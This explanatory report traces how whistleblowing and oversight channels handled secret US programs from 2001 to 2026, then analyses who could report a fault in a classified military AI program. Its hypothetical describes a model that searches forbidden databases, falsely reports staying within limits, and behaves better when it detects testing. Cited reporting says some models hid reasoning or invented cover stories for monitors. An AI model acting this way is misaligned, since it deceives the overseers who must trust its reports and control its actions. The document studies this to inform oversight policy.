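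On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a warrant when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. A 1978 law normally required a special court to approve this kind of eavesdropping. Bush also let the agency collect records of phone and internet traffic in bulk.

Joel Brenner, the NSA's inspector general, did not learn of the program until August 2002, ten months after it began, according to a draft history by his own office that the *Guardian* published in 2013. From then on he could check whether NSA staff were following the President's order, and in March 2003 he advised the agency's director, Michael Hayden, to report violations of it to the President. But he could not read the Justice Department opinions on whether the order itself was lawful. According to Barton Gellman's book *Angler*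 (2008), Brenner and the NSA's general counsel asked to see the legal analysis in late 2003, and Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, refused.

Few people at the Justice Department could check the legal analysis either. In 2008 Congress ordered five inspectors general to review the program, and their joint report found that a single OLC lawyer, John Yoo, had done the early legal work almost without review. The Justice Department's inspector general called this "extraordinary and inappropriate". New officials reread Yoo's opinions in 2003 and 2004 and found serious errors. Several of them threatened to resign in March 2004 before Bush changed part of the program.

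Only a few members of Congress were told about the program early on. According to a list of briefings that the administration released in 2006, most of the early ones went to the four leaders of the intelligence committees, and the full Gang of Eight did not meet about the program until March 2004. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote Cheney a letter by hand the same day. Because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or a lawyer, he wrote, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices so that he could later prove he had objected.

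Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005 and said that nobody had addressed his concerns. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, had attended the same briefings and did not remember Rockefeller objecting at them. Roberts said that a senator has many tools for putting pressure on the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have kept writing or demanded another meeting. But neither would have given him a lawyer or an engineer to consult, and without one he could not tell whether his worry was justified.

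Some lower-ranking officials tried to raise concerns about the NSA's warrantless surveillance program through official contacts. Diane Roark, the House intelligence committee staffer who oversaw the NSA, learned of it from NSA sources and took her objections to committee leaders and NSA director Michael Hayden, without success. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, approached a former colleague on the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who wouldn't discuss it. Tamm did not go to an inspector general. He told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he had called the *New York Times* from a pay phone in 2004.

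James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had the story ready for the *Times* that autumn, but the White House warned that publishing it would help terrorists, and the paper held it for more than a year. The *Times* published it on December 16, 2005, four years and two months after Bush's order. Bush confirmed the interceptions the next day. The administration moved the program under the special court in 2007, and in 2008 Congress passed a law, which Rockefeller helped write, permitting much of the surveillance. The government confirmed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records only after Edward Snowden's leak in 2013.

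### What lawmakers do with a secret they cannot share

Rockefeller's letter is an example of the mildest step a lawmaker can take, objecting privately and keeping a record. The intelligence committees also have formal procedures for making classified information public. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the Senate committee can vote to release it, and if the President objects within five days, the committee can take the question to the full Senate. The Senate has never used this procedure to publish a secret against a President's wishes. The House committee used its version in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, with President Trump's support.

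The procedure would not have helped Rockefeller in any case, because he would have needed the votes of colleagues who did not know about the program, and the administration had forbidden him to tell them.

More often, committees use their control over funding to cut or restrict a program in the classified part of a bill, which most lawmakers never read. This works only if the other committees agree. In December 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller and three other Democrats refused to sign the final intelligence bill because it funded an expensive program that they considered wasteful. The Senate intelligence committee had tried to end the program, but others in Congress kept funding it. The senators did not name the program, but reporters identified it as a stealth satellite. Newspapers reported in 2007 that the Director of National Intelligence had canceled it.

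Lawmakers can also hint at problems they aren't allowed to disclose. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government interpreted a surveillance law. In March 2013 he asked the DNI, James Clapper, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't say so in public, and few people understood his hints until Snowden's documents appeared three months later.

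A lawmaker who reveals a secret takes a smaller legal risk than an employee does. The Constitution's speech or debate clause protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, though their chamber can still discipline them or remove them from a committee. In 1995, Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had ties to two killings. The House ethics committee did not punish him because it found the rules unclear. Richard Nuccio, the State Department official who had told him, lost his security clearance. Nuccio's case prompted the 1996 OLC opinion that led to the fight over the whistleblower law.

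### The CIA's interrogation program

The CIA's inspector general did most of what the law expects, and did it fairly quickly. The agency began using harsh interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, on a prisoner at a secret site in August 2002, after the Justice Department approved them. That November the head of the CIA's clandestine service told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the program and a detainee's death in Afghanistan. In January 2003 the clandestine service chief also told Helgerson of allegations that officers had gone beyond what was authorized. Other employees separately told Helgerson's office that they feared the agency was violating human rights.

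Helgerson's staff interviewed more than 100 people and finished a long classified report in May 2004. They found that interrogators had threatened one prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and had waterboarded a second prisoner 183 times. The waterboarding also differed from the method the CIA had described to the Justice Department. Helgerson accepted that the program as a whole had produced useful intelligence, but said it was hard to measure how much of it came from the harsh techniques.

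The report had a temporary effect. Waterboarding had already stopped by the time Helgerson reported. In June 2004, CIA director George Tenet suspended the techniques, and the OLC withdrew its main 2002 opinion on torture. The OLC then wrote new opinions, and the CIA resumed most of the techniques, which it last used in November 2007.

Congress made little use of the report at first because few members could read it. The leaders of the two intelligence committees received it in 2004, but the committees' other members did not get it until September 2006, when Bush publicly acknowledged the secret prisons. An earlier objection had failed, as Rockefeller's did. In February 2003, after a briefing, Representative Jane Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel to ask whether the President had approved the techniques and to urge the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The CIA destroyed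 them in November 2005.

The press had meanwhile reported much of the story. The *Times* described waterboarding in May 2004, and the *Washington Post* revealed the network of secret prisons in November 2005. Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees that December. The government released Helgerson's report only in August 2009, with large parts blacked out, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. The Senate committee published the summary of its own investigation in December 2014. The committee concluded that the CIA had given Helgerson's office inaccurate information. The agency disputed this and many of the committee's other findings.

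In 2007 Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office and gave the job to Robert Deitz, who had been the NSA's general counsel during the surveillance program. Officers had complained that Helgerson's investigators were biased against them and left people under suspicion for years. The grievance was legitimate, but Hayden was investigating the office responsible for overseeing his agency, shortly after it had criticized the CIA's most controversial program. He announced in early 2008 that Helgerson had agreed to changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his staff. The changes were modest, but a future inspector general could easily have taken the inquiry as a warning.

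### Trailblazer and the people who complained about it

Trailblazer was a costly NSA project to find useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital communications. A small team inside the agency had built a cheaper system, ThinThread, which they believed did the job better and protected Americans' privacy. The NSA's leaders chose Trailblazer, arguing that ThinThread could not handle the volume.

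In September 2002 three retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, joined Roark in a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste and mismanagement, which auditors are good at judging. They used the lawful route, as did Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, who gave the auditors documents and testimony.

The audit took until December 2004. The auditors largely supported the complaint, finding that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system likely to cost more, take longer and do less than the alternative. They also recorded that NSA employees feared reprisal for talking to them. The Pentagon released a heavily redacted version of the audit in 2011.

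The audit's effect is unclear. Congress already distrusted the NSA's management of large purchases and had moved control over them to the Pentagon's acquisition chief in late 2003, a year before the auditors finished. Hayden told senators in 2005 that Trailblazer was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. Siobhan Gorman described its failures in the *Baltimore Sun* starting in January 2006, and the NSA abandoned it that year. Most estimates put its cost above $1 billion.

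Drake had been one of Gorman's sources, though he says he gave her only unclassified information. The FBI found him while looking for whoever had told the *Times* about warrantless surveillance. None of the Trailblazer complainants had done so. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, and in November they searched Drake's.

In April 2010 prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents at home. They argued that an official who breaks the rules on secrets commits a crime whatever his motive. His lawyers answered that some of the papers were copies of material he had kept for the inspector general's audit. The case collapsed in June 2011, after Judge Richard Bennett ruled that the government could use the documents only if it revealed more about them. Drake pleaded guilty to exceeding his authorized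 use of a computer, a misdemeanor, and received a year's probation. Bennett called the government's long delay "unconscionable".

John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had helped investigators identify Drake as a source for the audit and had destroyed records that might have helped his defense. If he was right, the confidential channel helped put Drake in danger. Even without proof of that, employees had reason to worry, because they could see that the FBI had searched the houses of the people who had complained lawfully.

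### David Rush's invented program

David Rush's crime was to use the rules for special access programs to protect a program that didn't exist. He joined the CIA in 2009 after lying about his degrees. Such lies also helped him reach a senior post, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026).

Around October 2025, Rush made up a special access program that supposedly needed luxury property in Florida. Gioino's *Former CIA official with Top Secret clearance admits to $194 million fraud* (2026) uses court papers to explain how he got the money. Rush's job let him both decide what a program needed and approve the resources for it, so in effect he approved his own spending. He held fake read-in sessions for contractors and had one sign a non-disclosure agreement. Between November 2025 and March 2026, on his instructions,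 a government contractor sent about $145 million to a company that billed for "consulting" and spent much of the money on four Florida properties. The contractor expected the government to reimburse it, according to WGAU's *Former CIA official pleads guilty in case involving $40M in gold bars* (2026).

Rush got the gold by making up a second story. He told an executive at a subcontractor that he had a sensitive assignment, involving about six people, in which cryptocurrency, diamonds or gold could be used. The firm then delivered 298 gold bars, which cost the government about $46.4 million, to a safe in his office. The court papers list 298 bars, with serial numbers that match the subcontractor's records, although early accounts of the search of his home reported 303.

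When a contracting official at the agency questioned the spending, Rush replied that the official had no "need to know" and claimed that high-ranking officials had authorized the program, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty*. Officials told the *Washington Post* that Rush had read two colleagues into the program, which kept them from discussing it with anyone else, and that he persuaded one of them to steer millions of dollars to it. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* (2026) relays that account and adds that the two may not have known they were part of a fraud.

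A real program of this kind would have appeared on lists that agencies must send to Congress, but Rush's would not have. The contracting official apparently had no way to check. An office that could tell contracting officials whether a compartment exists, without revealing what it does, would probably have stopped the payments.

The trigger for the CIA's inquiry into Rush is still unclear. Citing an FBI affidavit, Chappell (2026) reports in *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash* that Rush began asking for gold and foreign currency in November 2025. When the agency checked a storage space he used, it found only part of the cash, and it had no record of why he needed so much. The CIA then referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him on May 19, 2026. Published accounts mention no complaint to an inspector general.

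Someone inside the CIA may have warned about Rush's requests before the arrest. NBC News' *CIA puts senior officials on leave over officer arrested with gold bars* cites people familiar with the matter who said the agency had suspended several senior officials over how they handled the requests or early internal warnings about them. Officials briefed lawmakers in June, after the arrest. The Director of National Intelligence has since asked the Intelligence Community Inspector General to investigate.

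At first prosecutors charged Rush only over false claims for military leave. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-CIA Officer to Remain in Jail After Partially Sealed Hearing* (2026) reported that a judge kept him in custody in June as a flight risk. That month, his lawyer told the court that Rush had obtained the gold properly and had never claimed to own it. On October 6 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and admitted causing losses of about $194 million. He also admitted telling a foreign official about one of the government's secret human sources. He owes at least $195.4 million in restitution and faces up to 20 years in prison when a judge sentences him on January 28, 2027.

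Before Rush, a former Drug Enforcement Administration spokesman, Garrison Courtney, posed as a covert CIA officer and defrauded at least a dozen companies of more than $4.4 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former DEA Official Pleads Guilty to Elaborate $4 Million Fraud Scheme*. When victims asked why nobody had paid them, he accused them of leaking. He accused one doubter of being an Iranian spy, according to Federal News Network's *Ex–federal worker pretended to be CIA to steal millions*.

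### David Grusch and the limits of checking

David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, represented the National Reconnaissance Office on a Pentagon task force that studied unidentified aircraft. He says colleagues there and elsewhere told him of a program, hidden from Congress for decades, to recover and copy craft of "non-human" origin. Nobody outside the compartments can easily test this claim.

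Grusch used the lawful channels before he spoke publicly. He gave information to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2021, and in May 2022 he filed a complaint with the ICIG that also alleged reprisal. His lawyer was Charles McCullough, who had been the first ICIG. The website The Debrief published his account in June 2023, and he testified under oath to a House subcommittee the following month. He said he had interviewed more than 40 people over four years but had not seen any of the craft himself.

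The ICIG reportedly found Grusch's complaint "credible and urgent" in July 2022. His own law firm said the finding concerned his assertion that officials had improperly concealed information from Congress, and that his unclassified complaint did not give specifics of the secret information. "Appears credible" is also a low standard, as Atkinson's handling of the 2019 complaint showed. Supporters still often cite the finding as official backing for the story about alien craft.

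The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates UFO sightings, published its review of the historical record in March 2024. It found no evidence that the government or any company had recovered or copied extraterrestrial technology. The office interviewed about 30 people and traced the programs they named. Some were real secret programs that had nothing to do with aliens, and one was a proposal that the Department of Homeland Security had rejected. A piece of metal supposedly from a crashed craft was an ordinary manufactured alloy. The office concluded that a fairly small group of people had repeated the claims about alien technology to one another for years. Grusch never gave the office an interview, though its director said he had invited Grusch several times.

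Critics reply that the office belongs to the department it was investigating. The law gives it access to every compartment, but its staff can only ask for those they know about or that someone names. If officials had illegally kept a program off every list, the search might well have missed it. No search can completely rule out such a program, and people who already believe in it can take each denial as further proof.

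The review is still substantial evidence, because it checked specific claims and found specific ordinary explanations. The alien craft almost certainly don't exist. Some agency may have failed to tell Congress about a more ordinary program, but the public record can't settle whether that happened. Congress addressed the reporting problem in December 2023, when it barred spending on secret programs involving unidentified craft unless the agencies report them to the relevant committees.

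A witness can also be honest but misled. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Air Force officers had for decades hazed some newcomers to secret programs by telling them they would be working on alien technology. The newcomers signed non-disclosure agreements, and some never learned it was a joke. Like Rush's colleagues, they had gone through what looked like a proper read-in to a program that didn't exist, and secrecy prevented them from asking anyone whether it was real.

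### What the cases share

Insiders had doubts early in all three of the older cases. Brenner had questions about the surveillance program within two years, CIA officers raised concerns about interrogations within months, and the complaint about Trailblazer came four years before the project ended. The difficulty came later, in judging or acting on what they reported.

Secrecy repeatedly kept officials with sensible questions away from the people who could have answered them. Rockefeller had no lawyer or engineer to ask, Brenner could not read the legal opinion, and Rush's contracting official could not find out whether the program was real. Withholding information from them probably did more to protect these programs than punishing anyone did.

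How quickly a problem came to light seems to depend largely on whether the agency's leaders had a stake in it. The President had approved both the surveillance and the interrogations, and the NSA's director had backed Trailblazer. Rush was stealing from his own agency, so its director had good reason to call the FBI, which arrested him about seven months after the fraud began. The difference in speed may also be because missing gold is much easier to recognize as a problem than a flawed legal opinion. With only five cases, it is hard to tell which explanation matters more.

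Official channels produced work of lasting value even when they failed to stop the problem. Helgerson's report gave later investigators a detailed record from the time, and the Trailblazer audit showed that Drake and the others had been right to complain. But classified findings mostly changed policy permanently only after the press had reported roughly what they contained.

### The cases nobody can count

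These five cases can't show how often serious problems in secret programs become public, because in each case the problem, or at least the allegation, did. Suppose 100 serious problems had arisen since 2001 and the public had heard of ten. The public record would look the same whether inspectors general had quietly fixed 80 of the other 90 and ten had continued, or they had fixed ten and 80 had continued.

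The publicly known cases leave out problems that stayed hidden, which makes the channels look better than they are, but also problems that an agency fixed promptly after a complaint, which makes them look worse. For example, outsiders will probably never hear of a problem that an employee recently reported to the ICIG as an urgent concern if the agency has already corrected it.

The cases that surface also tend to be ones that reporters can explain to their readers, such as torture, eavesdropping and gold bars, and many people knew about the first two. The well-known scandals are therefore probably a poor guide to what happens when only six engineers know about a technical fault.

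The CIA came close to making a full count of its own problems in May 1973, when its director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report anything the agency had done that might lie outside its legal charter. The replies filled 693 pages, later known as the "family jewels", and described a program that had opened Americans' mail for about 20 years. A few senior lawmakers heard about the list privately, but the public learned of it only after Seymour Hersh wrote about the CIA's domestic spying in the *Times* in December 1974. Schlesinger's order uncovered serious problems that no complaint or inquiry had revealed, but it relied on employees' honesty and covered only one agency.

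The table gives the time from the start of each problem until the public knew of it, except where it states another starting point.

| Case | Began | Who inside knew | Lawful route tried | Time until public | What Congress did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | NSA staff, a few Justice Department lawyers, the NSA's IG from August 2002 | IG reviews; private objections by lawmakers and a committee aide | 4 years 2 months | Leaders heard briefings; a 2008 law permitted much of it | The *New York Times* |
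| CIA interrogation | August 2002 | CIA officers and Justice Department lawyers; the IG from November 2002 | IG review, finished in May 2004 | About 4 years to official confirmation | Banned cruel treatment in 2005; published its own inquiry in 2014 | Press reports, then a lawsuit and the Senate inquiry |
| Trailblazer | About 2000 | NSA managers and technical staff | Complaint to the Pentagon's IG in 2002; audit in 2004 | More than 3 years from the complaint to detailed press accounts | Moved control of large NSA purchases to the Pentagon | The *Baltimore Sun* |
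| David Rush | About October 2025 | Rush; colleagues and contractors he deceived | Internal CIA inquiry and referral to the FBI | About 7 months | Received a briefing after the arrest | His arrest and the court filings |
| David Grusch's claims | Decades ago, if true | Unconfirmed | Information to the Pentagon's IG in 2021; complaint to the ICIG in 2022 | About 2 years from his first report | Held a hearing; restricted spending on unreported programs | Grusch's own public account; the Pentagon found no evidence of alien craft |

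## Who could report a problem in a classified AI program

The Pentagon has published its plans for military AI and named the companies whose models run on its classified networks, but has published little about what the models do there. In a January 9, 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out a strategy for speeding up military AI. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy's seven central "Pace-Setting Projects." According to a War Department summary, they include AI-powered swarms, software agents for managing battles, and faster conversion of intelligence into weapons.

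The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, headed by Cameron Stanley, runs the department's AI tools. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it 30 days to decide how to measure each project's deployment speed and told it to report at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Project managers therefore have a regular reason to show that they are moving fast.

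On May 1 the War Department announced agreements to put commercial models on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) gives the date. Some of these networks hold information classified up to Secret, and others hold more sensitive material. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how the department would use the tools.

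Anthropic, whose models the military already used, is missing from the list because of a contract dispute. It wanted the contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two are now in court. In September, a senior official said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

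### One model and five people

Suppose a company adapts its commercial model under a secret contract so that the NSA and an Air Force unit can use it to pick out possible targets from intercepted signals. The program is an ordinary special access program, not a waived one. During testing, the team finds that the model reports staying within its limits even though the logs show that it searched databases it was instructed not to search. It does this less often when it detects that it is being tested. The managers decide to deploy it anyway, because the unit needs it and a person will check its suggestions.

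Nobody has reported such a case in a secret program, but the behavior is familiar from commercial models. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as saying that models "know when they're being tested".

Five people could report a problem. An engineer at the AI company, who is read into the program (formally given access to it), ran the tests, and a civilian in a Pentagon testing office has read the results. An NSA analyst will use the model, and an Air Force sergeant will work with its suggestions. The engineer's colleague, who isn't read in, worked on the commercial model that the program's model is based on.

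| Person | Main law | Whom the law lets them tell | Who decides a reprisal claim over a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA analyst | ICWPA and the intelligence reprisal law | Superiors, inspectors general, the DNI, the intelligence committees | The agency head, after an inspector general investigates |
| Pentagon civilian | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | The Pentagon's inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, Congress within limits | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court |
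| Air Force sergeant | The military whistleblower law | The chain of command, any inspector general, any member of Congress | The Secretary of the Air Force |
| Read-in engineer | The Pentagon contractor law, or the intelligence reprisal law | The Pentagon's inspector general, contract officials, GAO, Congress | The agency head, and under the contractor law a federal jury |
| Colleague who isn't read in | The Pentagon contractor law and state law | The same recipients, plus some state officials | Depends on the law she uses |

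The analyst has the clearest route, because she is the only one who works for an intelligence agency, and the urgent concern procedure was written for such employees. But if the inspector general doesn't find her complaint credible, she needs a security direction before she can go to the committees, and the agency head who must provide it may want the model deployed. The procedure covers only intelligence activities. Sorting intercepted signals clearly qualifies, but picking targets for an air strike may not, so her complaint would be safer if it focused on the NSA's use of the model.

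The civilian's job is better protected because a board outside the department can reinstate him, though the board can't review the reasons if the department revokes his clearance. He may also show classified test results to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. But the 1989 act protects him for giving classified information to Congress only if the head of a non-intelligence agency classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources and methods. This model works on intercepted signals, so its logs would probably reveal sources and methods.

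Nobody may lawfully stop the sergeant from going to any member of Congress. But the law protects only lawful communications, and most members aren't read in to the program, so she could tell her own representative little more than that she had a concern. The military law gives her no procedure for handling the secret part, though she can also use the ICIG's procedure if the Air Force has assigned her to an intelligence body. She may know the least of the five, since she sees only that some of the suggested targets look wrong.

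The engineer knows the most. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report gross mismanagement, lawbreaking connected with a contract, or a danger to the public. If the Pentagon denies her reprisal claim or takes too long, she can ask a federal jury to decide it, which none of the three government employees can do. The government could still ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, which can end a case.

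She can't easily tell whether section 4701 covers her, because it excludes reports by an intelligence contractor's employees about an intelligence agency's activities, and this program belongs partly to the NSA. If the exclusion applies, she has to rely on the intelligence reprisal law, under which an inspector general can only recommend a remedy. Section 4701 also gives her no new right to disclose secrets, so the Pentagon's rule against contractors passing special access material to Congress still binds her. GAO is on her list of recipients too, but she might not find anyone there with access to the program. Her safest course is to go to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose staff can get access, or to the ICIG, since the NSA is involved.

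Her colleague knows that the commercial model deceives testers and has noticed some coworkers move to a locked facility. Neither fact is necessarily classified. The contractor law protects any employee of a Pentagon contractor, whether or not she is read in, and the ICIG accepts complaints from employees of intelligence contractors. She therefore has more lawful routes than she might expect, but she lacks evidence. She can report that the model has a dangerous tendency, but she can only guess where the government uses it, and managers could truthfully reply that she knows nothing about the program.

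### Whether deception is an urgent concern

The definition of an urgent concern doesn't mention AI. The analyst would have to show that the model's behavior is a "serious or flagrant" problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, and not a difference of opinion about public policy. She has a good case, because any auditor would recognize that a tool is defective if it searches where it shouldn't and then misreports what it did. She would say the same of a human analyst who did this.

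Her manager could reasonably answer that every advanced model does this to some extent. Coxon called models' awareness of testing "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", and an inspector general might ask why something so common is flagrant here. The manager could also answer that deciding how much risk to accept is his job. The January strategy supports him by directing the department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend). On this view, the managers are carrying out the Secretary's policy, and the analyst merely disagrees with it.

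Her case then depends largely on what the official who approved the deployment had been told. If he read the findings and accepted them, the complaint looks like a policy dispute, and she may lose. If the managers left the deception out of the test report, nobody with authority decided to deploy despite it, and she can complain about a misleading record instead of about risk. She can also argue that the managers can't have weighed the risk properly, because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will fail less often in testing than in use.

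A whistleblower reporting a defective model would have a stronger case if she could show that the agency told Congress the model had passed its tests, because she then wouldn't have to argue about how serious the defect is. But people inside a compartment rarely see what their agency tells congressional committees.

Other complaints about AI are closer to policy disagreements. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that records released in a lawsuit show the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An employee who complained that a model refused too few orders would be objecting to something the customer had asked for, whereas no customer asks for a model that misleads its testers.

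The inspector general would have 14 days to judge the complaint, perhaps without anyone on staff who has tested a language model. It would be easier to judge in one respect than the 2025 complaint about Gabbard, which depended partly on an official's motive, because logs can be checked. But the logs are likely to be compartmented, which would make the complaint harder to share. The analyst might be wise to write a first page that describes the problem without secret details and gives the location of the logs.

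### Whether it is a danger to the public

The other four have to fit the problem into different categories, one of which is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The best-known case about that phrase involved Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A vague or distant danger isn't enough, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that courts haven't required a catastrophe either.

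By that test, what the model is used for matters more than its deception. If it only summarized documents, the danwould be slight. If it suggested targets, it could get people killed within days of deployment, so the harm would be both soon and serious. The managers would reply that the harm is speculative because a person checks every suggestion. The complainant would answer that this person relies on the model's own account of what it searched, which the tests showed to be false. It is less clear whose safety counts. The people most at risk are foreign civilians and American troops, and a cautious lawyer wouldn't assume that "public" includes both.

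"Gross mismanagement" may be an easier fit, at least for the civilian. The board that hears his claim uses the term for decisions that create a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's ability to do its job. The policy objection is also weaker under the 1989 act, which protects disagreement with a lawful policy decision only if the employee reasonably believes the decision shows gross mismanagement, lawbreaking or a danger to the public.

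### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that describes the example almost exactly. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Naming national security would remove much of the doubt about whose safety counts. An employee who proved reprisal would get her job back with double back pay, and she could sue if the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide her complaint.

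The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. Both people at the AI company would qualify, whether or not they had been read into the program. The bill doesn't appear to cover federal agencies, so it would do little for the other three.

The bill never mentions classified information, and it protects only a "lawful act". An employee may tell any member or committee of Congress about a danger, but the bill doesn't make it lawful to reveal secrets to one who isn't cleared to hear them. An engineer who read only the list of recipients could easily miss this. The list also omits inspectors general, who are among the officials most likely to have the right clearances. An inspector general's office might count as a "law enforcement agency", but an engineer shouldn't have to risk her career on that interpretation. The bill doesn't deal with security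 clearances either, so an engineer who lost hers could win her job back and still be unable to do it.

*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by the AI whistleblower advocacy group AIWI, identifies the words "appropriately respond" as another weakness. A company that deployed the deceptive model with extra monitoring could call the monitoring an appropriate response.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law by early December. The defense bill was still before Congress on December 8, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers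 National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### State law

Without a federal law written for them, staff at AI companies rely on "patchy state laws" or try to present a safety concern as a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). Going to the SEC works only if the company has misled investors. Most state laws protect only reports that someone broke the law. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that California's law protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local rule. New York's law also covers reports of dangers to the public that aren't illegal.

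California's AI safety law, SB 53, comes closest to the example. The incidents it addresses include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But it protects employees who report a danger only if that danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects. The final text covers those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

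SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The colleague who isn't read in could therefore use it to report what the commercial model might do in the company's other products, but probably not what it might do for the Air Force. The engineer could hardly use the law, because California's Attorney General, one of the officials it names, has no special right to hear federal secrets.

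### When staff can resign and speak

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superhuman AI. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

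*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, based on what more than two dozen people said in November. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of those models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

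People who speak out can lose money even when their work is unclassified. Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer who gives a reporter classified test results risks prison, a more serious penalty than the firing and lawsuit an employee usually risks by breaking a confidentiality agreement.

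The engineer in the example could also resign and lawfully post nearly everything that Coxon did, since he warned about AI in general and revealed no particular fault. But she couldn't answer the first follow-up question, or even say that the program exists if it is unacknowledged. A reporter might not find two dozen people to compare with her, because there may not be that many outside management who know about the tests.

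Mills also reported a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. If they stayed there, outside researchers would have no public version in which to find the same fault, so finding and reporting it would depend more on employees, including those who aren't read in to the secret work. LawAI argues that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks.

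### Channels designed for AI

Several proposals would give the government more information about AI problems, but most rely on companies to provide it. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes a plan for a central Pentagon program to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A report alone couldn't be grounds for "adverse contract action", so a company would have less reason to hide a fault. This protection wouldn't help an engineer whose managers had decided not to report a fault. The firm warns that the plan's definitions are extremely broad and that the extra work could slow development.

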